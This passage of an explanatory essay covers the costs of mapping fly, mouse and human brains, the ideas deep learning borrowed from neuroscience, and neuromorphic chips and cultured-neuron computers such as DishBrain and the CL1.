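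| Eon's fly | Wiring of 139,255 neurons | Simplified neurons; a simulated body |
| Digital sphinx | A worm's wiring | A fly's body; a trained network between them |

### From a fly to a mouse to a person

Mammal brains are much harder to copy. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. That cubic millimetre contains roughly 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's. The researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, so they could compare what cells did with how they were connected. By January 2025 they had proofread the axons, or output fibres, of just over 1,700 neurons.

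The next table shows what a complete map would require. The data figures assume uncompressed images with a resolution of 10 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, and the table applies that price to every species.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Image data | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |
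| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Proofreading at FlyWire's rate | 33 person-years | 16,500 person-years | 20 million person-years |
| Largest detailed map so far | Whole nervous system | 0.2% of the brain | 0.00007% of the brain |

The cost estimates for mammals are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated. In the human sample, experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain. At their hourly rate of $1,000–5,000 per machine, the imaging alone would cost between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion.

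The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and the cost per neuron has halved roughly every 5.3 years since 1986. If that continued from 2025, a mouse connectome would cost $1 billion in about 2040 and a human one in about 2094. If AI reduced the halving time to two years, the human date would be about 2051. Such a speedup is plausible because the newest software makes about a tenth as many of the most important tracing errors as earlier programs did. Other researchers are trying to avoid much of the proofreading by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which software can use like a barcode to match up broken fragments.

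Recording a mammal's brain in action may be harder than mapping it. Technicians can take years to image dead tissue, but they have to record neurons while the animal is alive, and light scatters too much in a mouse's brain to reach single cells deep inside. The best recordings cover about a million neurons near the surface, just over 1% of the total, and measure each only twice a second. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons at once, let alone a person's.

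Computing power is a smaller obstacle. By one estimate, a simple model of a mouse brain needs only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one modern chip can supply, but several times more memory than such a chip has.

### Missing data or missing principles

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. They proposed a good test, which is to teach an animal something before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers it and can also learn. Researchers now have a map of the fly's wiring, but a model whose connections never change could not pass the full test because it could not learn.

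Missing data explains much of the shortfall. Modellers of the worm and the fly lack measured connection strengths, the properties of most individual cells, and the rules by which synapses change with experience. Emulators can fairly reply that they have had little chance to collect this data, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their executive summary proposes a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers would measure everything they can in worms, young zebrafish and flies, then remove details from the models one at a time to find out which matter. They would also use the data to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and apply those predictions to mammals. The people making these recommendations, including Shiu, have a stake in the field, but they also name tests that could prove the approach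 wrong.

The strategy would have to work with incomplete data. A fly's brain has about 20 billion pairs of neurons, far too many to test them all. Only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse, so one group of researchers proposes to measure only those two million or so. But the worm's neurons often affect cells they have no synapse with. If the fly's do too, measuring only connected pairs would miss those signals.

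Researchers also don't know which features of a neuron an emulator can leave out. They need to know this to build one, and it is a principle about how brains work. Markram and Modha could not settle the question in 2009, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call it unresolved. More data will help answer it only if researchers compare models with and without each feature, as Lappalainen's group did with the wiring. Nobody has shown that an emulator also needs a theory of intelligence, which Sandberg and Bostrom said it could do without.

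The fly results give some reason for optimism about brain emulation, because a very simple model of each cell was enough to predict parts of two behaviours. But these results are a poor guide to mammals, which depend more on learning. An emulation of a person would need accurate rules for learning even to hold a conversation and remember it afterwards. Expecting a human emulation before mid-century therefore looks optimistic, even if computers are fast enough. Whether such an emulation would understand anything or be conscious is a separate question about its substrate.

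## Deep learning and what it left out of the brain

Today's leading AI systems use only a few ideas from nerve cells and animal behaviour, most of them borrowed before 1990. Their engineers left out nearly everything that researchers emulating worms and flies are trying to include.

### What engineers took from brains and animals

The artificial neuron dates from 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts described a nerve cell as a switch that fires if enough of its inputs are active. A cell with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both are active, so it computes "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". Such switches could be used to build machines, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb calls the framework "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired.

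These cells could not learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by changing the weights of its connections. Its rule was roughly

change in weight = step size × (correct answer − machine's answer) × input

If the machine's output is correct, its weights stay the same. If it outputs 0 when it should have output 1, the weight of every active input goes up, which makes a 1 more likely next time.

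Deep learning's most detailed borrowing from the brain came from research on cats. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex and found that some respond to a line at a particular angle in one small part of the scene, while others respond to the same line anywhere nearby. Kunihiko Fukushima built layers of such detectors into an artificial network in 1980, and LeCun and others developed the idea into convolutional networks, which slide a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, so a row of pixels 0, 0, 5, 5 becomes 0, 5, 0, and the 5 marks an edge. A "pooling" step keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the network still finds the edge if it moves slightly.

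Engineers also let networks reuse the same weights at every position in an image, a shortcut that brains lack. Connecting every pixel in a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million weights, but a three-by-three filter applied across the image needs only nine. A brain has a separate physical synapse at each position and no obvious way to copy strengths from one to another.

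Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, owes more to animal behaviour than to cells. An animal that has learned to expect food after a bell will also respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if the light itself never came with food. Hassabis and colleagues explain that this effect helped to inspire temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one:

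error = reward + *g* × (value of what comes next) − (value of the present)

Here *g* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the bell has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, and *g* is 0.9. When the bell follows the light, no food has arrived yet, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the light's value rises. Programs that play backgammon and Go at expert level have used this method. Neuroscientists later found that neurons releasing the chemical dopamine broadcast a similar error signal. However, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signal varies too much between brain regions to be a single number.

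| Source in biology | What engineers built |
|---|---|
| Nerve cells that fire at a threshold | Units that add up weighted inputs |
| Pathways that strengthen with use | Adjustable weights |
| Layers of local detectors in the visual cortex | Convolutional networks |
| Randomness in how neurons fire | Dropout, which switches off random units during training |
| Conditioning experiments on animals | Temporal-difference learning |
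| Theories of how the hippocampus replays memories | Experience replay, which stores past episodes and trains on them again |

Almost everything in the table belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. The threshold cell comes closest to the implementation level, but deep learning keeps only what the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls a caricature of it.

### Spikes, cell types and chemistry

Most artificial units produce a number that corresponds loosely to a neuron's firing rate and omits the timing of individual spikes. Sometimes this loses little. Cobb describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the maggot's body stretches, and a single number can represent that rate well. But *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) says that some cortical neurons fire with reliable timing when researchers repeat a stimulus, and a rate would not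 capture any information in that timing.

Artificial networks also have far less variety than brains. Units in a layer usually follow the same rule, while real neurons differ in shape, the chemicals they release and how they respond. Their branches process signals before passing them to the cell body. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

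The brain's chemistry has no clear counterpart in deep learning. Neuromodulators are chemicals that spread widely and change how whole regions of the brain respond over seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that nobody would know where to put such effects in an artificial network.

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, complained about these omissions early. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) called most such networks "unrealistic in important respects". He was right about them as models of the brain, but engineers wanted machines that worked.

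Some researchers now want to restore some of the brain's detail to artificial networks. Srikanth Ramaswamy's team found in preliminary work that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. Ramaswamy warns that each added detail requires more computing power, so the useful amount may be small. Al Mubasher and Awad describe a longer history of such additions, including networks that have internal memory, change in continuous time, or communicate in spikes. Engineers still train nearly all of the largest networks with backpropagation or a closely related method.

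### Why backpropagation is hard for neurons

Backpropagation has to work out how much each unit contributed to an error, including units several layers from the output. Suppose a unit feeds two output units through weights of 0.5 and −2, and both outputs are too low by 1. Making the unit more active would raise the first output a little and lower the second a lot. Its correction is

0.5 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1.5

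so the unit should become less active. The calculation uses the strengths of the unit's outgoing connections, which a computer can look up. A neuron sends signals out through its synapses, but nothing obvious sends their strengths back. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

*The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists further difficulties. The method needs exact gradients, meaning precise measures of how the error changes with each weight, and the correction for every layer depends on the output of the whole network. Ordinary training also alternates between a forward pass, which produces an answer, and a backward pass, which spreads the corrections, whereas brains do not seem to stop perceiving in order to learn. Spikes are also a problem because a neuron either fires or does not, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect that the calculation could follow. Engineers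 who train spiking networks get around this by treating the spike as a smooth curve during training.

Other training methods avoid some of these difficulties. In feedback alignment, errors travel back through separate connections with fixed random strengths, and the forward weights gradually adjust until that feedback becomes useful. Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that none of the alternatives has matched backpropagation at the largest scales, which they attribute partly to hardware. AI chips are built for large, dense multiplications and handle small local updates inefficiently, so the comparison is not quite fair to the more brain-like methods.

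An experiment on mice suggests that the brain may do something similar to backpropagation after all. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex and gave the mouse a sugary reward when one group became more active and the other less. According to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the mice learned to do this within a week, and the two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn.

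This is good evidence that the cortex can send different corrections to different neurons, which many neuroscientists had doubted. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation, because other learning methods also tailor their corrections. Backpropagation is distinctive in correcting units whose effect on the result passes through many others. The experimenters had connected the chosen neurons directly to the reward, so the experiment did not isolate that case.

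Modellers have tried to show how a brain could approximate backpropagation. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) simulated a cortex in which some cells represent what the brain perceives and others represent errors. Errors travel through their own connections, learning is continuous, and each synapse uses only nearby signals. The model approximates backpropagation across many brain areas, whereas two earlier models that calculated errors inside dendrites failed with more than two areas. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* reports that a different dendrite-based method can train several layers. These simulations show that neurons could approximate backpropagation, but confirming that they do would require recordings from real neurons.

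### How attention works in a transformer

The leading language models use a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. It represents each word as a list of numbers and uses a step called attention to adjust that list according to the surrounding words. For each word, the model calculates a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are also lists of numbers. To update a word, it multiplies the word's query by each word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

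weight of word *j* = e^(score of *j*) ÷ (sum of e^(score) for all the words)

The new list is the weighted sum of the values. Take the phrase "river bank", with only two numbers in each list. Suppose the first number in each value stands for water and the second for money, and the query for "bank" is (1, 1).

| Word | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
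| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (4, 4) |

The updated list for "bank" is 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.27 × (4, 4), or about (8.4, 1.1), which is mostly about water. Suppose "savings" replaces "river" and has the same key but a value of (0, 10). The result is then about (1.1, 8.4), which is mostly about money. Real models use much longer lists, rescale the scores and repeat the process through many layers. Backpropagation trains the weights that produce the numbers, so nobody chooses them by hand.

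The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that most cognitive neuroscientists use "attention" to mean favouring some information because of what a person expects or wants, whereas attention in a transformer measures how strongly every pair of words is related. The transformer's operation is also awkward for neurons, because it multiplies one set of activities by another, while a synapse can multiply incoming activity by its own strength. Nor does a transformer track time internally. It receives all the words at once, each tagged with its position, and it adds its own output to the text and processes the longer text instead of holding recent events in memory.

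The origin of attention is more disputed than its mechanism. Hassabis and colleagues say it was borrowed from biology, because some earlier vision programs chose where to look next, as primates do, and later programs selected items from memory in a similar way. Zador and colleagues also connect transformers to how the cortex prioritizes relevant inputs. But in a 2024 interview with Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador called transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI", the movement to base AI on neuroscience. He said they looked very little like anything he expected to find in a brain, and attributed their success to how well they suit graphics chips.

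Zador's earlier view fits the calculation better. A primate looks at one part of a scene to avoid having to examine the rest. A transformer can compare every word with every other, which for a thousand words means up to a million scores. Both give some information more weight, but the queries, keys and values do not come from neuroscience.

### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

A network whose design borrows little from the brain might still end up working like a brain. To test this, researchers typically record brain activity in people reading sentences, give the same sentences to a language model, and fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity. They then check how well the formula predicts brain activity for new sentences. Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT has found that people and artificial networks can process sentences in similar ways. In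 a 2024 preprint, the group reported that different networks develop activity resembling both one another's and the brain's. Jenelle Feather, another neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that today's AI systems resemble parts of the brain far more than any earlier models did.

Others see similarities between the design of transformers and that of the brain. König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, propose the transformer as an analogy for the cortical column, a small vertical unit of the cortex. In 2022 James Whittington told Quanta Magazine that models of the brain's navigation system were mathematically equivalent to a transformer. These models include grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

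Trafton reported in *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* that MIT researchers analysed more than 11,000 networks trained on navigation tasks. The networks produced activity like that of grid cells only when researchers had given them very specific constraints that real brains do not have. Anyone who saw only the successful networks could easily and wrongly conclude that learning to navigate is enough to produce grid cells.

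Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota objects more generally that researchers understand neither brains nor large networks well, so comparing them is like "the myopic leading the myopic". A formula can also predict brain activity from a model because both reflect something simple about the sentences, such as how unusual the words are. The similarities are still worth explaining, and they make it more plausible that some solutions to language do not depend on the brain's details. But they do not show that a model and a brain reach those solutions by the same steps, just as Tuthill's walking fly did not show that a worm's wiring controls legs.

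### Hassabis, Sutton and Zador on what to borrow next

Hassabis and colleagues argue that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. If an algorithm performs disappointingly but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to persist with it. This is a modest claim, and experience replay is a good example. But engineers didn't need evidence that the brain uses backpropagation or anything like the transformer before investing heavily in them.

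Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that people should build much less into their machines. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI and finds the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers build in their own understanding of a problem, which helps at first but later holds them back, and a general method that can use more computation eventually wins. In chess, massive search beat programs based on human strategy. Search won again in Go about 20 years later, combined with learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that programmers should build in search and learning and let the machine discover the rest.

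Sutton's argument counts against imitating how people believe they think, but much less against learning from brains. He worked with Andrew Barto on temporal-difference learning, one of the clearest borrowings from animals. He also concedes that vision networks kept convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", and convolution reflects what Hubel and Wiesel found. Cheaper computation also does not produce a good general method by itself. Somebody had to invent backpropagation and the transformer, and Sutton does not explain where the next such idea will come from.

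The NeuroAI camp thinks the next advances in AI will come from studying animals. Zador, Escola and colleagues, including LeCun and Matthew Botvinick, make this case in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). Botvinick also wrote the 2017 paper with Hassabis, so the camps overlap. Zador admits he was wrong about language models. Until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he insisted that none would be any good without experience of the physical world. He then tried to catch it out by asking what was wrong with shoelaces made of uncooked spaghetti. The early version struggled, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length.

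Zador concluded that language is a more closed system than he had thought, and only a small part of intelligence. Animals have been evolving for about 500 million years, and language probably appeared within the last million. He therefore rejects the usual argument that machines need not copy brains because aircraft do not copy birds. A 747 carries cargo better than birds do, but he compares building a machine that can do anything a person does to building one that can swoop down and catch a fish, and he thinks people who want that should study how birds do it.

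One of his examples is how animals balance competing goals. Engineers usually combine goals into a single score, such as

total = *a* × (dishes washed) + *b* × (people not stepped on)

and then struggle to choose *a* and *b*. A hungry animal forgets food when a predator appears, and evolution can add new drives without upsetting the old ones. Zador admits that nobody knows how brains manage this, so he has identified a problem that animals solve but not yet a principle that engineers could use.

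In 2026 Zador and colleagues named three gaps they thought larger models alone were unlikely to close: dealing with the physical world, learning after training ends, and using energy and data efficiently. They accepted that larger models might bring further gains.

### What the systems can do in late 2026

The case that AI needs more biology is weakest in mathematics. Zador and colleagues themselves report that language models, which have no spikes, cell types or brain chemistry, now solve open problems in mathematics, pass professional examinations and write working code.

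The leading models also handle paraphrased questions, ambiguous prompts and odd formatting with a fluency that Zador and colleagues think would have seemed impossible five years earlier.

The physical gap is narrowing too. Legged robots can now walk on natural terrain using learned gaits, and programs trained by reinforcement learning race drones at champion level. But Zador and colleagues observe that robots in ordinary surroundings have to cope with unknown friction, unexpected forces and mistakes they cannot undo, and that no machine can yet make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They partly blame the usual practice of having separate teams design a robot's body and its controller, whereas animals' bodies and brains evolved together. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, which the nervous system uses to adjust its grip.

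Systems that interpret images can also fail when conditions change. Zador and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to read medical scans at one hospital but does worse at another with different scanners, patients and procedures, and cannot correct itself.

Relatedly, language models are poor at recognising what they do not know. If the training text on a topic is sparse or contradictory, a model may invent a fluent answer. A person who has never done any plumbing knows they know nothing about it. Zador and colleagues think models lack this awareness because they keep no record of what they have and have not experienced.

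These failures may have causes other than missing biology, since engineers borrowed most from the brain in vision and least in mathematics. A program that fails at a new hospital may have been trained on images from too few kinds of scanner. Mathematics may also have advanced faster partly because it is easier to practise. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, while a robot has to practise on real objects or in an imperfect simulation.

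### A model's reading and a child's listening

The best argument that deep learning is missing a biological principle is how little data people need. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that children learn language from fewer than 100 million words. The table compares this with the training data of two language models, counting each token as three quarters of a word. Meta trained the newer model, Llama 3, on about 15 trillion tokens.

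| Learner | Words | Compared with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Under 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | About 225 billion | More than 2,000 times as many |
| Llama 3, 2024 | About 11 trillion | More than 100,000 times as many |

In a lecture at Stony Brook University, Zador argued that brains do not learn from trillions of data points and that AI should learn in a way closer to how people and animals do. The table supports him only in part, because the models learned far more than a child does, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Developers also had little reason to train on less text while it was plentiful.

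The BabyLM Challenge required entrants to train language models on no more than 100 million words. On the organisers' tests, the winners beat models trained on trillions. The winning design was a modified transformer, trained with backpropagation. Many other entrants tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text and moving on to harder material, but this mostly didn't help. The tests covered grammar and basic comprehension, so the results don't suggest that a model trained on so few words could prove theorems. They do suggest that ordinary engineering can close much of the gap between machines and humans in learning a language.

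Children also learn from more than words, so a count of words understates their experience. Moravec counted a million fibres in the optic nerve and ten images a second. At that rate, a four-year-old awake for 12 hours a day has received about 6 × 10¹⁴ signals from each eye, some 40 times the number of tokens in Llama 3's training. But most of these signals repeat what came a moment before, and children born blind also learn to talk, so vision cannot fully explain how children learn language.

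Zador's own explanation is that most animal behaviour depends on circuits specified by the genome, which learning then refines. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, and a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, more than 100,000 for every byte. The genome therefore cannot list every connection and must instead contain rules for growing circuits.

Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov tested this idea, which they call the genomic bottleneck, on networks that recognise images. They trained a small network to predict the weight between any two units in a larger one. The small network contained 100 to 1,000 times fewer numbers, yet the large network it generated worked almost as well as the original without further training. The generated network was also better at learning new tasks, perhaps because the compression had kept what was generally useful and discarded the rest.

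This principle is plausible, but AI may not lack it. A model's training could serve as both its evolution and its childhood, in which case a fair comparison with a child would begin only after training ends. By then a language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but it usually cannot keep what it has learned. Zador and colleagues point out that text in a model's working context disappears between sessions, and that looking up documents does not change what the model knows.

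Neuroscientists can describe in some detail how animals form lasting memories. The hippocampus stores an episode after one or a few exposures, the cortex learns slowly from many, and replay during sleep gradually transfers memories from the hippocampus to the cortex without overwriting older knowledge. Experience replay, a method used years ago to train programs to play video games, borrowed part of this arrangement. Lasting memory is therefore a better candidate for a principle missing from deep learning than learning from fewer words, especially for robots and for jobs in which every workplace is different. Engineers may still find a way to provide it without copying biology, as they did with language.

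## Neuromorphic chips and living neurons

Deep learning copies little of the brain's design and none of its material. Nearly all of today's models run on digital chips, which need far more power than a brain. Some engineers are trying to narrow this gap with neuromorphic chips, and others grow real neurons on electronics. Their results show how the material affects a system's energy use, speed, learning and lifespan, and how easily it can be copied.

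### Why a brain runs on 20 watts

The brain uses only 20 watts, about a fifth of the body's energy. It needs so little partly because it stores and processes information in the same place. A synapse holds the strength of a connection and also applies it to each signal that passes. A conventional computer stores a neural network's weights in separate memory, and moving a number to the processor often takes more energy than multiplying it.

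Neurons also send few pulses. By Carlsmith's figures, about 10¹⁴ pulses cross the brain's synapses each second, give or take a factor of ten, so each one costs roughly

20 watts ÷ 10¹⁴ pulses per second = 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules

Finally, neurons are slow and imprecise. A digital chip needs a voltage high enough that noise almost never turns a 0 into a 1, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. Neurons work at about a tenth of a volt and make more errors, which the brain tolerates because many cells contribute to each task.

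The brain's advantage in energy efficiency depends on how much computation it does. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) calls the brain a million times more efficient than a supercomputer. That is right if the brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, because a supercomputer of that speed uses about 20 megawatts and the brain uses about 20 watts. But if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip matches its speed at about 700 watts, only 35 times the brain's power.

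### Language models on a neuromorphic chip

Intel's neuromorphic chip, Loihi 2, has 120 small cores. Each core stores its weights beside the circuits that use them and works mainly when a message arrives. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in a machine called Hala Point, which can simulate 1.15 billion neurons using at most 2,600 watts. This is almost 10,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain uses, although Hala Point can run its neurons up to 20 times faster than biological ones.

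IBM's NorthPole chip, from Modha's team, no longer uses pulses but still places memory next to processing. IBM reported in 2023 that the chip recognised 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a similar manufacturing process. But NorthPole can only run networks trained on other machines, and large models do not fit on one chip.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, tested a language model with 370 million weights, redesigned to suit such hardware. Within each layer a weight can only be −*c*, 0 or *c*, so the chip adds and subtracts instead of multiplying, and it can skip the 35% of weights that are zero. In place of attention, the model keeps a running memory:

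new memory = *f* × old memory + (1 − *f*) × new input

The model calculates a new *f*, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. The work per token therefore stays the same however long the text is, whereas attention processes more earlier words as the text grows. The table gives the energy per token in millijoules. The Jetson is a small Nvidia chip for portable devices.

| Model and chip | Writing, 500 tokens | Reading, 500 tokens | Reading, 16,000 tokens |
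|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned model, Loihi 2 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Redesigned model, H100 | 10,100 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary transformer of similar size, Jetson | 723 | 11.7 | 11.5 |

Loihi 2 does better than the H100 at writing and at reading short texts, but for long texts the H100 uses a quarter of the energy and is about 13 times faster. The writing test also puts the H100 at a disadvantage, because the chip handled one request at a time, while data centres normally share each chip among many users. The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary version that may still improve.

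The redesigned model is also weak, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for a slightly larger transformer. Generating text takes about 17 watts (0.405 joules per token × 41.5 tokens per second), which is nearly as much power as a whole human brain uses, for a model with 370 million weights. These results make neuromorphic chips promising for battery-powered devices that serve one person, but they give little support to Eliasmith's expectation that human-level machines would run on such chips.

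### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used living cells instead of imitating them. Their DishBrain system connected a layer of neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle hits a moving ball. Some of the cells came from the brains of mouse embryos, and the team grew others from human stem cells. Each dish held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper on the experiment.

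The cells grew on a grid of electrodes that could both stimulate them and record their activity. The game ran in a loop:

1. Eight electrodes delivered the ball's position. The choice of electrode gave its height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, gave its distance.
2. A computer measured activity in separate "motor" regions of the dish. Activity in one region moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.
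3. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

The team could not reward a dish of neurons with food, so they relied on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should change their activity in ways that avoid the random pulses.

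The researchers ran 239 sessions in which cultures played normally, and 160 control sessions. The controls were dishes of liquid without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and simulations in which random noise moved the paddle. The researchers compared the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes with the average in the next 15.

Only the cultures that played normally improved, and by the end they beat every control. The average improvement was roughly 0.9 times its standard deviation across sessions for human cells and 0.6 times for mouse cells, estimated by dividing the reported test statistics by the square root of the number of sessions. The effect is clear, but the play was far from skilled, since the team counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The human cultures began worse than the dishes without cells, so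 part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. The sample was also small, with all 239 sessions coming from 20 cultures.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested the feedback. Cultures improved over time when they received the regular and random pulses, but not when the team replaced the pulses with silence or let the ball bounce on after a miss. This is good evidence that feedback changed how the neurons behaved, but weaker evidence for the free energy principle, because random pulses might simply disrupt whatever connections had produced the miss.

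The word "sentience" in the title caused more argument than the results did. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant the term in a technical and deliberately modest sense. They also pointed out that "intelligence" has at least 71 published definitions, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

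The definition makes the claim true but much less interesting, because a thermostat that learns a household's routine also responds to its sensors through an adaptive internal process. Most people take sentience to mean the ability to feel, which a Pong score can't measure. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones gave a fairer description to the Science Media Centre, calling the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

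### What the CL1 has shown

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, now sells a machine called the CL1. It can run the video game Doom, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 neurons per unit, while Schottlender and colleagues give 800,000.

The largest study so far, *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), is by researchers from Cortical Labs and Honda. They had cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid, using a signal that showed whether the food was to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Over more than 4,000 hours, they tested 1,296 ways of delivering the signal and found 12 that consistently produced learning. In the best 1% of cases, the share of correct moves rose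 from 39% in the first round to 53% in the fifth, compared with 33% expected by chance.

The cultures also scored 18–25% higher than a small artificial network trained for the same number of moves. The network needed at least four times as many rounds to match them. This supports the claim that neurons learn from few examples, but the comparison is by number of moves, not time or energy. With the best settings, each move took two to four seconds, and feedback took twice as long. A programmer could solve the task with one rule for each signal. Picking the best cases by score favours lucky ones, although Zhou and colleagues report that their settings also worked in other cultures.

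Schottlender and colleagues in Dresden got more modest results from a CL1. They converted images of handwritten digits into pulses and trained ordinary software to identify each digit from the neurons' response. In the best session, the system distinguished 0 from 1 with 95.6% accuracy. It had already reached 91.9% before the neurons received any feedback, so most of the accuracy did not depend on their learning. With four digits, accuracy fell to 50.6%. All the results came from a single culture.

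Thompson (2026) reports in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* that Cortical Labs has since linked 15 units, which improved their performance on learning tasks. In October the company used neurons to direct a robot dog to a target on a simple map, though Nield (2026) notes in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* that the technology is not yet especially fast or efficient.

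Other laboratories compute with organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. They often use *reservoir computing*, in which researchers send a signal into the tissue and train software to read the answer from its complicated response. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this method with feedback like DishBrain's. In 2023 Hongwei Cai and colleagues used reservoir computing with an organoid to tell eight speakers apart by their vowels, with about 78% accuracy. Because the software does at least part of the learning, a good score shows that the tissue transforms signals usefully, but not how much the tissue has learned.

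Living neurons have not yet saved any energy. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1 units and found a median power of 22.7 watts. A human brain uses slightly less and has about 100,000 times as many neurons. If cultured neurons use as much energy as those in a brain, the 800,000 in each unit need about 0.0002 watts, and nearly all the rest goes to electronics and keeping the cells alive. The same equipment could support larger cultures, but according to Nexithon Technologies, nobody has published a benchmark showing a saving.

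### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, explains why a material that uses less power might still be worse for learning. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), he contrasts digital computers with analogue ones, which calculate directly with physical quantities such as voltages. A learning method could exploit one analogue chip's quirks at very low power, but because no two of these chips are exactly alike, the weights it found would not work properly on another. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

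A digital model is immortal in the sense that anyone with the weights can run it on a new machine. Copies can also learn together. If training would raise a weight by 0.03 in one copy and lower it by 0.01 in another, both copies can raise it by the average, 0.01. Thousands of copies can train on different material this way, and each gains from all of it. A mortal machine can only teach another by producing answers for it to imitate, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

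| | Brain | Digital model | CL1 |
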